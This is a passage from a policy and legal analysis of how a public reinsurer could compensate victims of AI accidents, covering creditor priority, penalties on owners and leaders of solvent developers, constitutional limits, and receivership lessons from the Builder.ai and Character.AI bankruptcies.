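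Bebchuk and Fried's argument suggests that the reinsurer should behave more like a careful lender. It could charge a higher premium to a developer that had pledged most of its assets, or limit secured borrowing as a condition of cover. But it may not use that power. Bebchuk and Fried noted that governments could in principle adjust their tax claims to reflect a company's secured debts, but generally don't. The AI reinsurer would need a high rank among creditors if it charged every developer the same premium, but a partial priority might be enough if its premiums reflected each developer's debts.

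Even a reinsurer with top rank can recover only from assets the developer owns. Critics told Bebchuk and Fried that lenders would avoid weaker collateral rights by leasing assets to borrowers instead of lending against them. Suppose the secured lenders in the example had bought $10 billion of data centers themselves and rented them to the developer. The developer would own only $8 billion of assets, so a reinsurer with top rank would recover $8 billion instead of $18 billion. This is a serious weakness for AI, because many developers rent much of their computing power.

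The higher rank should apply only against loans made after the law takes effect, because existing lenders have already set their interest rates. All injury claims should have this rank, wherever the victims live. If only the reinsurer had it, the reinsurer would take all $18 billion in the example, leaving injured people outside the scheme worse off than if the scheme did not exist.

*Claim Durability and Bankruptcy's Tort Problem*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observes that giving injured people top priority in bankruptcy has broad academic support but has not yet led to legislation. It proposes relying instead on the ability of injury claims to survive bankruptcy, and questions the convention that a company's assets leave bankruptcy free of old debts. If injury claims followed a business to its buyer, the buyer would offer less for it, and the seller's lenders would bear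 part of the cost without any change in the official ranking of creditors.

### Victims who come forward late

Some harm takes years to appear. A person may develop a chronic illness after an outbreak, or discover long after a cyberattack that criminals have used their stolen medical records. Unlike the Manville asbestos trust, a reinsurer with access to public borrowing could pay late victims in full, so the filing deadline could run from the day a person discovers the harm.

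Recovering the money is harder, because by then the developer's assets may be gone. Suppose $4 billion of the $19 billion in claims appears only after the receiver has paid the creditors. If the reinsurer could claim only what it had already paid, it would have filed for $15 billion:

| Rank of the reinsurer's claim | Recovery if it can claim all $19 billion | Recovery if it can claim only $15 billion |
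|---|---|---|
| Equal to unsecured creditors | $6.3 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Ahead of everyone | $18 billion | $15 billion |

If the reinsurer's claim ranked first, the mistake would cost it $3 billion, which would go to the secured lenders. The law should therefore let the reinsurer file a claim for a reasonable estimate of its future payments. The receiver could keep the disputed part in reserve and release it to the other creditors if the late claims never came. Unlike the reserve in a victims' trust, which delays payments to injured people, this one would delay payments to lenders.

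### Who covers what the developer cannot repay

A $20 billion accident may be small compared with the disasters public reinsurance would exist to cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports an industry estimate that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion of direct damage. If the developer in the example caused that much, the reinsurer would pay $99 billion and lose $91.4 billion of it with ordinary rank, or $81 billion with top rank. As disasters get larger, the ranking matters less and the scheme depends more on other sources of money.

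Private insurance would cover little of a catastrophic loss. According to CSIS, specialty AI policies reach only $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly had about $300 million of cover. The $100 billion estimate comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 industry report, which forecasts that insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. Even then, it forecasts that the worst risks will need special arrangements, possibly including government backstops. CSIS also cites two insurance scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who think worries about insuring AI are exaggerated because existing policies already pay some AI claims. They may be right about everyday losses, but the market could cover those and still be far too small for a catastrophe.

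*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes requiring developers to buy private insurance, with an industry pool to absorb recurring losses and federal reinsurance to cover rare disasters. CSIS recommends a similar structure but gives the pool a different role. It cites a sketch in which private insurance pays roughly the first $500 million, an industry pool pays losses above that up to the low tens of billions, and the government pays the rest. A $20 billion pool funded by developers would cover the remaining $19.5 billion of the example's losses, and taxpayers would pay nothing. In a $100 billion disaster, taxpayers would pay $79.5 billion before any recovery.

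CSIS wants Congress to prepare the federal layer but phase it in, because nobody can set sensible terms without data on AI losses. Waiting for data is reasonable for premiums and limits, but Congress could enact the pay-first rule and the order of payment at the start, since neither depends on that data. If a disaster came first, officials would have to write these rules in a hurry, as the Swiss government did for Credit Suisse's bonds.

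Trout would rely more on a specialized insurer. Developers could form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its customers, and pay premiums that reflected their risks. If they didn't, the government could make cover compulsory and push insurers into a joint company to provide it. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. The plan is attractive because insurers have expertise in estimating risk. Nuclear insurers once estimated that a reactor would have a serious incident about once in 400 years of operation, which proved roughly right. A government report at the time estimated once in 20,000 years.

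A mutual with few members would have trouble paying for a catastrophe, though, and its board might hesitate to accuse a fellow member of breaking the rules. A public reinsurer could have the mutual inspect developers and set prices, while deciding for itself whether to pursue a breach.

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes charging rival developers for damages beyond what the responsible company could pay. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Friedman hopes that shared liability would lead developers to monitor one another and share safety tools. He acknowledges that it would have little effect if courts rarely held developers liable.

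The charge could also come when the other developers are short of money. AI Frontiers expects a catastrophe to sharply reduce the value of AI companies generally. The reinsurer could borrow from the Treasury, pay the victims immediately and collect from the industry later, as the FDIC would after a Title II resolution. Spread over five years, the $12.7 billion loss in the example would cost the other developers about $2.5 billion a year before interest. An $81 billion loss would cost them about $16 billion a year, which might bankrupt some of them. Taxpayers would then have to bear part of the loss or wait much longer for repayment.

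The proposals differ most in how they treat a developer that has behaved badly:

| Proposal | Source of money | Treatment of a developer at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Stetler | Private insurance, industry pool, federal reinsurance | Eligibility criteria that can change over time |
| Trout | Developer-owned mutual or joint insurance company | Insurers can normally refuse a claim after a breach |
| CSIS | Private cover, industry pool, staged federal backstop | No rule in the backstop recommendation |
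| Friedman | Charge on rival developers | Payouts can be loans that the responsible company must repay |

Eligibility criteria like those Stetler proposes can keep a careless developer out of the scheme, but a drafter would still have to decide what happens to victims when an insured developer turns out to have violated the criteria. If the insurer can refuse the claim, the victims bear the loss. Friedman's loans come closest to the pay-first rule, because the money reaches victims and the responsible company still owes it. He also suggests cutting that company off from government grants and legal safe harbors. But a loan to an insolvent developer is one more claim on its remaining $18 billion, so the duty to repay has its full effect only on a company that survives the accident.

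## Penalizing the owners and leaders of a developer that is still solvent

A failed bank's shareholders lose everything because nothing is left for them after the bank's debts, not as a punishment. A developer that breaks the safety conditions of its public reinsurance may still own far more than it owes. Its owners would then lose far less than a failed bank's shareholders, unless the law added a penalty that banking law lacks.

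Suppose an AI system again causes $20 billion of harm and private insurance pays $1 billion of it. This time the developer has $300 billion of assets and only $15 billion of debt, so its shareholders' stake is worth $285 billion. The reinsurer pays the victims $19 billion and proves that the developer broke a material condition. The cost to shareholders depends on what the law lets the reinsurer do next:

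| Penalty | Cost to shareholders | Proportion of their stake |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment | $19 billion | 6.7% |
| New shares issued to the public fund | $19 billion | 6.7% |
| Repayment plus an equal surcharge | $38 billion | 13.3% |
| Cancellation of all shares | $285 billion | 100% |

Canceling the shares would cost the owners about 14 times the harm. If the law allowed seizure only on insolvency, this developer could not be seized until the harm passed $286 billion. That rule is the easiest to defend in court because it follows banking law. It works well for a small developer ruined by an accident, but in effect it only requires a rich developer to repay the harm.

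A company can also be solvent on paper but short of cash. Trout doubted in 2025 that OpenAI or Anthropic could absorb a sudden $20 billion liability without new investment. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, reports that Anthropic now has $131 billion on hand. It also reports roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. These commitments are not ordinary debts, since the company gets computing power in return. But if customers left after an accident, the company might be unable to pay for them, and a developer that looked rich in the first week could be insolvent within a year. The reinsurer should therefore be able to demand security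 as soon as it pays victims, and to stop dividends and share buybacks until the dispute is over.

### Repayment and a surcharge

Repayment puts the developer roughly where it would have been without reinsurance, which can be enough to make it careful. Suppose a safety test costs $150 million and skipping it creates a 1% chance of the accident. Skipping the test is more expensive than running it, because the developer would face an expected bill of $190 million from the reinsurer, and it would owe nothing if it ran the test.

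If the reinsurer can prove only half of all breaches, the expected bill falls to $95 million, and the developer saves money by skipping the test. A surcharge equal to the repayment brings the expected bill back to $190 million. In general, the total charge should equal the loss divided by the probability of proving the breach. However, a regulator would have to estimate that probability, and a developer with good records should not pay more because its rivals hide theirs.

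A surcharge can also address harm too large for any company to repay. Even this developer could not pay the damages from a $1 trillion disaster, so the scheme would have to charge for serious breaches that inspectors discover before anyone gets hurt. Regulators and developers would dispute the probability of a disaster that had never happened, so the law would probably need to set the surcharge by a published scale based on the type of breach and the size of the company.

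### Paying in shares

The developer could instead issue new shares to the public fund. If it had 1,000 million shares, issuing another 71.4 million would give the fund 6.7% of the enlarged company. The existing owners would bear the same $19 billion loss, but the developer would keep its cash and could continue paying for security and safety work.

Like the PG&E fire victims, the fund would bear the risk of a fall in the share price, though it could wait for a better price before selling. If the shares halved in value, its stake would be worth $9.5 billion. Using the average price over several months after the accident to set the number of shares the fund receives would make that number harder to dispute. The larger drawback is that the state would profit from a company it was supposed to restrain. Making the shares nonvoting and requiring the fund to sell them within a few years would reduce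 this conflict of interest but not remove it.

Nonvoting shares would also protect the other investors. *When a Bailout Is a Taking* (2014), a law review comment, notes that a controlling shareholder normally owes duties of care and loyalty, but that the United States appears not to owe them when it is in control.

The rescue of the insurer American International Group (AIG) shows why the law should authorize such a stake beforehand. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent AIG $85 billion on terms that gave the government a majority of the company's equity. Starr International, a large shareholder, sued. According to *Fifth Amendment Recent Case*, a *Harvard Law Review* note, the trial court held that the government had taken the shares illegally, because no federal statute let a Federal Reserve Bank take over a private corporation. An appeals court threw out that ruling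 in *Starr International Company v. US* (2017). It held that Starr could not bring the claim because it belonged to AIG, so the court did not decide whether the stake was lawful.

Another possible penalty, debt that converts into shares when a developer commits a breach, is of limited use. In a failed bank, bail-in reaches the bondholders after the shareholders have lost everything. In a solvent developer, the shareholders still have $285 billion, and writing off $10 billion of bonds would make them $10 billion richer. Converting the bonds into shares of equal value would strengthen the company's finances but penalize nobody. Converting them on terms that favored the bondholders would hurt the owners, but it would also give the bondholders a reason to hope for a breach.

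A bond could instead require the developer to pay the reinsurer, not the investors, after a proven breach. Investors would want more interest from careless developers, so owners would pay for carelessness before any accident. But the investors would bear the loss afterwards. Such bonds would also need a precisely defined trigger, since the dispute over Credit Suisse's bonds was largely about whether the event named in the contracts had occurred. They make more sense as a reserve for disasters whose losses exceed the developer's equity than as a penalty for its owners.

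### Forfeiture for grave breaches

A company racing its rivals might treat even a $38 billion bill as a cost of doing business. Friedman argues that the first developer to sell a highly capable system could gain a disproportionate share of the market and easier access to capital. If its owners expected to make $500 billion by ignoring a condition, the threat of losing the company might stop them even if a surcharge tied to the harm did not.

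The case against forfeiture is that most shareholders have no say in the decision. A pension fund with 0.1% of the developer would lose $285 million over a breach it knew nothing about. The threat could also make matters worse, because leaders who expected to lose everything would have more reason to hide an accident and no further penalty to deter them from continuing.

Forfeiture is easier to justify if it applies only to people who made or knowingly approved the decision. It could cover deliberately deceiving safety inspectors or continuing to operate a system after a final order to stop. Banking law similarly lets regulators close a bank for willfully violating a final cease-and-desist order. The law could order a sale of the company and give the other owners their share of the proceeds, minus the repayment and the surcharge. They would lose control of the business but keep most of its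 value.

### Keeping a company alive after a catastrophe

Friedman's plan to charge rival developers for a catastrophe raises the related question of how much the responsible company must pay first. The simplest answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which the rivals would pay nothing until the responsible company could pay no more, much as state insurance guaranty funds pay only after an insurer becomes insolvent. In the $20 billion example, the rivals would owe nothing.

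Friedman doubts that this is always wise. A developer might be close to a major safety advance when the accident happens, and its failure could disrupt that work. Its staff and assets might also go to less scrupulous companies or foreign competitors. As alternatives, he suggests a fixed sum, a percentage of what the company could pay, a decision by a public authority, or exhaustion with exceptions.

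The choice matters most in a very large disaster. Suppose the developer in the example causes $200 billion of harm and private insurance pays $1 billion. Under an exhaustion threshold, the developer pays the other $199 billion. If the rivals instead start to contribute once the developer has paid half of its $285 billion capacity, it pays $142.5 billion and they pay the remaining $56.5 billion. Its owners then keep a stake worth $142.5 billion.

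Friedman's reasons justify saving the laboratory, but not letting the old owners keep it. A bridge bank preserves a business and its staff under new ownership, and an AI law could do the same for an insolvent developer. An exception for valuable companies would also encourage every leading developer to claim that it was near a breakthrough. Trout uses "charity hazard" for the carelessness that can follow when a company expects a government bailout. If an authority could choose to spare a developer, it should at least have to make the company repay its rivals, as Friedman's conditional loans would.

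### Why bank shareholders lose in court

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Bank shareholders have repeatedly argued that the seizure of a bank is a taking, but courts have generally rejected the claim.

In *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States*, a company that owned about 90% of a bank sought compensation after the Comptroller of the Currency declared the bank insolvent and appointed the FDIC as receiver. In 1994, the appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. It reasoned that banking had long been heavily regulated, so anyone who bought a bank should have known that the government could take control of it in such circumstances, and that the owners had never had a right to keep the government out.

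*Branch v. United States* (1995) comes closer to the problem of a solvent developer. When one bank failed, the FDIC charged the losses to another bank owned by the same holding company. The second bank had been solvent until then, but it could not pay, and the authorities seized it. The trial court called this an uncompensated taking. The appeals court reversed, treating the charge as a debt that Congress had imposed on banks under common ownership rather than as the confiscation of particular property.

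Shareholders may also lack the right to sue. In *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. US* (2022), investors in the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac challenged an arrangement that sent nearly all of the companies' profits to the Treasury. The Federal Circuit held, as it had in the AIG case, that the injury was to the companies and not to the shareholders directly.

An AI law could rely on these precedents only in part, because AI developers have no comparable history of government seizure and their current investors bought shares without any warning that it could happen. *Branch* suggests that Congress would be safer creating a debt tied to the loss than canceling shares. If Congress created that debt only after an AI accident, the law would also invite a challenge for being retroactive. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court blocked a law that made a company pay for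 retired miners' health care decades after it had left the coal business.

### Collecting a debt without keeping the surplus

*Pung v. Isabella County* (2026) concerned a Michigan family that owed $2,241.93 in property tax. The county sold the family's home, which it had assessed at $194,400, for $76,008 and at first kept all the money. The Supreme Court held that the family was entitled to the sale price minus the debt, but not to the home's full market value, at least if the county had conducted the sale fairly.

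If courts applied that rule to the developer, the government could collect the $19 billion it is owed, but it could not use the debt to justify keeping the rest of the $285 billion company. The owners could still lose heavily if the whole company were sold in a hurried auction. If the auction raised only $120 billion, the government would keep $19 billion and return $101 billion, and the owners would have lost $165 billion from the low price alone.

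The developer's owners would have an argument that the family lacked, because shares are easier to divide than a house. A court might ask why the government sold the whole company when 6.7% of it would have been enough. The Supreme Court discussed an 1879 Massachusetts case in which a sheriff sold nine of a taxpayer's cows when seven would have covered the tax, and the taxpayer recovered the full value of the other two.

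A penalty that goes beyond the debt is subject to a different limit, the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines, which can apply to a forfeiture that serves partly to punish. Under *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), such a forfeiture is unconstitutional if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offense. Canceling $285 billion of shares over a late report would almost certainly fail that test. A surcharge equal to the harm would be much easier to defend, and taking all of a founder's shares for deliberately deceiving inspectors might fall in between.

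The government argued in the Michigan case that the ban covers only fines connected with crimes, a reading that could exempt a civil penalty on a developer. The justices left that question open. A prudent drafter would assume the ban applies and set penalties in proportion to both the harm and the fault.

### Consent in exchange for reinsurance

When a developer joins the scheme, its board could sign an agreement to repay, pay the surcharge or issue shares after a proven breach, and the company would disclose those terms to investors. People who bought shares later would know the risk and could pay less for them. The disclosure would give them some of the advance notice that the long history of bank regulation gave the bank's owner in *Golden Pacific*.

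The Supreme Court has accepted such bargains when the government offers something valuable in return. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), it held that a pesticide maker had no takings claim over trade secrets it submitted for a license, if it knew at the time that the government might disclose them. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of a farmer's crop. A court would therefore give more weight to a developer's consent if reinsurance were optional and the government charged less for it than the risk was worth. If every developer had to join before doing business, a court might treat that consent as a formality.

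Even with consent, courts generally refuse to enforce a contract term that sets damages far above any likely loss, so the surcharge needs a basis in statute as well as in the agreement. The agreement would also bind the government. After the savings and loan crisis, one court rejected a bank owner's takings claim but found that the government had broken its contract. A reinsurer that changed the safety conditions halfway through a policy could face a similar contract claim.

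A good agreement would be narrow, listing the material conditions, the repayment formula and the maximum surcharge, and leaving forfeiture to the courts. Few investors would finance a company that had agreed to surrender all its shares whenever an official found a breach, and those who did would want a very high return.

### A hearing before the penalty

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government to take property without due process, which normally means notice and a fair hearing. In *Constitutional Problems Associated with Dodd-Frank Title II*, testimony to a House committee, Merrill argued that Title II probably violates this rule. Its only court review is a secret 24-hour proceeding before the takeover. Creditors and shareholders receive no notice, and anyone who reveals the case can go to prison for up to five years. Merrill thought the procedure also violated free speech and reduced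 judges to approving the executive's decisions. The legal scholar Kenneth Scott wrote that the power to seize companies under Title II goes far beyond banking law and poses serious constitutional problems.

Bank seizures also happen without a prior hearing, but Merrill (2014), in *Dodd-Frank orderly liquidation authority*, points to two differences: regulators have usually discussed a bank's problems with its managers for some time before they close it, and the bank can challenge the seizure in court afterwards. He proposes letting the FDIC take over a financial company immediately and giving everyone affected a full hearing soon after, with no limit on the issues a judge could consider. He concedes that a court would be reluctant to undo a takeover by then, but he thinks the prospect of review would discourage abuse. No court has decided whether he is right. Eleven states challenged Title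 II, but a district court dismissed their suit, ruling that they could not yet sue.

The argument for acting first is weaker for a solvent developer. Secrecy protects a bank from a run, but a developer has no depositors who could run. If its systems were still dangerous, an authority might need to stop them within hours, but it could decide who pays after a normal trial. The reinsurer would already have paid the victims, so they would lose nothing from the delay.

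Merrill also notes that the Constitution requires bankruptcy laws to be uniform. In 1982 the Supreme Court struck down a statute that dealt with a single bankrupt railroad. Congress could probably create a special insolvency procedure for all large AI developers, but a bankruptcy law aimed only at the company that had just caused an accident would be unlikely to survive a court challenge.

### Parents and thinly funded subsidiaries

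The example assumes that one company builds the AI system and owns all the assets, but many corporate groups are more complicated. Google DeepMind, for instance, belongs to Alphabet, whose search and advertising businesses would easily cover a $19 billion bill. That bill would be 0.6% of the value of a parent worth $3 trillion. Canceling the parent's shares over an AI breach would punish investors in many unrelated businesses, while a surcharge based only on the AI unit's revenue might be too small to matter to the parent. Tying the surcharge to the harm avoids both problems.

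The opposite danger is a subsidiary with too little money. Suppose the parent puts a risky system into a subsidiary with $2 billion of assets and collects most of its profits as fees. After the accident, the reinsurer can recover at most $2 billion of its $19 billion, because limited liability protects the rest of the group. US courts rarely make a parent pay a subsidiary's debts unless the parent has seriously abused the arrangement.

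The scheme could close this gap by refusing cover unless the parent guaranteed repayment. It could also copy the law in *Branch* and make affiliated AI companies responsible for one another's debts to the reinsurer. The second approach would let the reinsurer collect from assets, such as data centers or the rights to a model, that the group had moved to a sister company. But it would raise borrowing costs for affiliates that had nothing to do with the accident.

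The scheme needs a rule for which groups must join. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. A company might fall under the rules once its annual spending on AI research or computing power passed a threshold. The paper notes that a limit based on the computing power used in training would probably have missed o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that outperformed many larger ones at coding. Regulating developers suits a liability scheme because the reinsurer needs a company it can pursue that has money. If the law counted spending across the whole group, a developer could not avoid the rules by dividing its work among subsidiaries.

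### Staff with shares and founders with votes

AI developers pay many employees partly in shares. An engineer with $2 million of stock would lose about $133,000 under a 6.7% dilution and all of it under full cancellation. That engineer may have had no part in the breach, or even have reported it. If many employees left as a result, the developer could have nobody who understood the system that caused the accident. The authority could let the developer grant new shares to staff who had done nothing wrong, which would shift their part of the loss to the other owners.

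Founder control raises almost the reverse problem, since a founder can have most of the power and little money at stake. Anthropic's filing offers a detailed example, though it doesn't concern a breach. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide, but no right to profits. The founders' voting power stays the same no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues.

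A public fund that held 6.7% of such a company would therefore take value from the founders without reducing their control. Each founder holds about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. With a 6.7% dilution, each would lose the equivalent of 16 million shares before the gift but 3.2 million after it. A financial penalty would give the founders less reason to be careful once they have made the gift.

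Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, limits the founders' power. It uses its special share, which gives the trustees no financial rights, to elect a majority of the board. After a breach, it could in principle replace the company's leaders without the government's help. Mowshowitz is less confident in this safeguard. He reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which he describes as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

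A reinsurance scheme could suspend special voting rights after a grave breach. Anthropic's rules offer a usable model, because the Class F share's votes follow those of the public shareholders if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote it. A developer could agree in advance that its special votes would follow the public shareholders' votes for, say, two years after a court found a deliberate breach. The founders would keep their money, but the public shareholders would decide whether they stayed in charge. Those shareholders might still back leaders who had made them rich, so this would not replace a regulator's power to remove individuals.

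### Penalties for leaders

A reinsurer would not control a solvent developer the way the FDIC controls a failed bank, so it would need either the legal power to order a leader's dismissal or the developer's agreement to it. Merrill notes that an officer with an unexpired employment contract has a property interest in the job. A developer's leaders would therefore be entitled to a hearing, though they could be suspended before it if leaving them in place would be dangerous.

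Bans from the industry, limits on severance and lawsuits for damages would work for a solvent AI developer with little change. The Title II clawback would need a new trigger, because it applies only after a company has failed, and a wider definition of pay. A founder with a $500,000 salary and $3 billion of shares would lose only $1 million if the law took back two years' salary. The clawback should include share grants and profits from share sales. It should also count shares the founder has given away since the breach, and recover their value from the founder rather than from the recipient, such as a charity. Merrill lists executive clawbacks among the parts of Title II that could lead to takings claims, which is another reason to write the terms into contracts before anyone earns the money.

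A fair standard of fault would rise with the severity of the penalty:

| Penalty | What the authority would have to prove |
|---|---|
| Dismissal | The leader was in charge of the work where a material breach occurred |
| Recovery of recent pay | The leader failed to take ordinary care to meet a written safety condition |
| Ban from the industry | The leader knew of the breach or recklessly ignored it |
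| Loss of the leader's own shares | The leader deliberately broke the condition or concealed the breach |

Strict liability would be simpler, but experts still disagree about which AI safety measures work, and a leader can follow the best available advice and still have a disaster. Ordinary negligence is a fair standard for recovering a leader's pay if the law measures it against conditions the developer accepted in writing. A judge could then check whether the leader ran the required test or ignored a failed one, instead of deciding in hindsight which risks the leader should have foreseen.

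The law could presume that the chief executive and the person who certified the developer's compliance were responsible for a breach, as Title II does for a financial company's top officers. Either person could rebut the presumption by showing what they had done to prevent the breach. If the chief executive had overruled a safety chief's written warnings, the safety chief should keep their pay and career. Otherwise the people best placed to stop a breach would have good reason to refuse the job.

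## Running, selling or closing a developer after a takeover

If a developer can't repay the reinsurance fund from its own cash, the fund has to recover its money from whatever a receiver can get for the business. A failed bank mostly owns loans and securities, which other banks know how to value. A developer's main assets are computer files, contracts and employees, some of which could be gone within days.

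### What a receiver could sell

| Asset | Can a receiver sell it? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Models the developer trained itself | Usually | Theft, or lawsuits over the training data |
| Models adapted from another company's | Only as the license allows | The other company refuses consent |
| Chips and data centers it owns | Yes | Lenders hold them as collateral |
| Rented computing power | Sometimes | The supplier cuts off a customer that hasn't paid |
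| User data | Within the limits of privacy law | A court or regulator blocks the transfer |
| Customer contracts | Usually | Customers leave |
| Staff | No | They resign |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, a law firm's guide, explains that the law usually protects weights only as trade secrets, and that this protection requires the company to take reasonable steps to keep them secret. A failing company that lays off its security staff therefore makes its weights easier to steal and weakens its legal claim to them.

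A bankrupt company can normally transfer its contracts to a buyer, but it needs the licensor's consent to transfer a nonexclusive copyright or patent license. Some federal courts don't even let the bankrupt company keep such a license for its own use. A company that built its product on a licensed model could therefore lose the product if it files for bankruptcy where those courts have jurisdiction.

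*AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, adds that a company that only accesses another firm's model over the internet may have very little to sell. The paper does not cover companies that build and run their own models. A leading developer would have more to sell because it owns its weights, though it may still depend on licensed data and rented chips. Congress could give an AI receiver the FDIC's power to transfer contracts without the other party's consent.

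Canceling contracts can hurt victims too. Suppose the receiver in the earlier $20 billion accident cancels the developer's data center leases, and the landlords claim $6 billion in damages. The $8 billion left after the secured lenders would be split among $30 billion of unsecured claims instead of $24 billion, so the reinsurer would recover $5.1 billion instead of $6.3 billion.

A bankrupt company that promised users not to transfer their personal information can sell it only if the sale fits the privacy policy, or if the court appoints a privacy ombudsman and finds no sign that the sale would break the law. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the court held that state privacy laws still applied, and it eventually approved a sale to a nonprofit affiliated with the founder.

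### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a British company that sold an AI service for building apps, was worth about $1.5 billion at its peak, according to Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025). It had overstated its projected 2024 sales by 300%. Viola Credit, one of its lenders, seized $37 million from Builder.ai's accounts and left it with $5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025). The company filed for Chapter 7 liquidation in Delaware in June 2025.

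The Builder.ai case offers practical lessons but settled little about how courts should treat AI models, because it was largely about allegations that the company had exaggerated what its AI could do. The lender took most of the cash before any court was involved, so a receiver for an AI developer would need the power to freeze accounts on the first day. Builder.ai also owed $85 million to Amazon and $30 million to Microsoft, according to The Stack. Both sell cloud computing, and a developer may depend on such a creditor to stay online.

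Customers and staff fared badly. The National (2025) reported that one LinkedIn commenter asked how customers would get the code for finished apps they had paid for. Two months after the American filing, nobody had started formal insolvency proceedings in Britain. BusinessCloud reported that about 200 former employees there could not claim government redundancy support because claims required a case number from those proceedings. An AI victims' fund should avoid this problem by paying once the reinsurer certifies the accident, whether or not anyone has filed for insolvency.

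### The Character.AI auction

On October 12, 2026, the maker of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy. The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Families had sued it, saying that their teenage children had killed or harmed themselves after using the app. The chief executive blamed the bankruptcy on legal, regulatory and operational problems, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

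Keeping the app online was expensive. The company spent $56.1 million on computing power in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, according to court papers described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. At that rate, it would lose more than $20 million between the filing and December 31, when the sale was due to close.

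The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that the winning bidder offered $24.7 million in cash, plus other benefits that brought the total above $32 million. The bid covered Character.ai's app, brand, models and 58 computing contracts. Disney offered another $20 million for a license to some of the technology. Together, the offers came to about 5% of the $1 billion at which investors had valued the company in 2023.

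The buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed one day before Character.AI chose it to open the bidding. The original contract did not name the buyer's investors, although the company later disclosed that a New York investment firm backed it. Forty-two attorneys general objected that the deal did not limit what the buyer could do with users' private chats (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The FDIC, by contrast, vets bidders before a bank sale begins.

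*Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the sale no longer includes accounts belonging to users under 18. That may not protect every child. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states had warned that the app lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025, so it had probably recorded many minors as adults. They also noted that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary ban on open-ended chats for minors. The court was due to consider both deals on December 7 and 8.

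### The first days

A bankruptcy auction can take weeks to organize, but a receiver who takes over after a serious AI accident would have to make some decisions within hours. A sensible order would be:

1. Secure the weights. The receiver finds every copy, including those held by cloud companies and business partners, replaces passwords and access keys, and blocks large downloads. A stolen copy can't be recovered the way a stolen truck can.
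2. Decide which models keep running. The model involved in the accident stops, unless stopping it would be more dangerous. Others continue if a safety regulator agrees, and an older version may be able to replace the one that has stopped.
3. Keep essential customers served. Hospitals, utilities and emergency services come before people using a chatbot for entertainment. Bankruptcy law lets some customers keep a license to a failed company's technology, but that may not help a customer who only had online access to a model. The receiver therefore has to keep the service running or help the customer switch.
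4. Retain safety and security staff. The receiver guarantees their wages and offers bonuses for staying a fixed time. Many employees left Character.AI because they doubted it would survive.
5. Preserve evidence. Investigators need the test results, internal messages and records of what the model did, and the reinsurer needs them to prove a breach. The order to stop deleting records should go out in the first hour, even though sorting them will take months.

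The receiver also needs cash from the start, because suppliers may demand payment in advance. Chafetz and colleagues warn that a bankrupt AI company may struggle to borrow if nobody is sure what it owns. The reinsurance fund could lend the money and rank first for repayment, as the Treasury does under Title II.

### When the best asset is the model that caused the harm

A developer's most valuable asset may be the same model that caused the accident, and selling it could put more people at risk. Bad loans make a failed bank less valuable, but they don't usually endanger whoever buys them.

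Suppose the $18 billion of assets in the earlier example consists of $8 billion of cash and chips, $5 billion for the model that caused the accident, and $5 billion for everything else. The secured lenders' collateral covers all of it. The table shows how much the reinsurer would recover toward the $19 billion it paid to victims (in billions of dollars):

| Receiver's choice | Value of the assets | Recovery with ordinary rank | Recovery with top rank |
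|---|---|---|---|
| Sell everything | 18 | 6.3 | 18 |
| Retire the harmful model and sell the rest | 13 | 2.4 | 13 |
| Close the business and keep only the cash and chips | 8 | 0 | 8 |

If the reinsurer's claim has ordinary rank, selling the harmful model earns it about $4 billion. If it also covered the buyer, a second accident of the same size would cost it another $19 billion, so it would expect to lose money on the sale if the chance of a repeat were above about one in five. A safety regulator would reject a much smaller risk. A receiver who answered only to creditors would have no reason to consider the risk of a second accident.

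A safety regulator should therefore decide whether anyone may use the model again, and the receiver should sell only what the regulator allows. The reinsurer would bear part of the cost of these restrictions by recovering less. Because the scheme pays victims first, their compensation would not depend on putting the model back into use.

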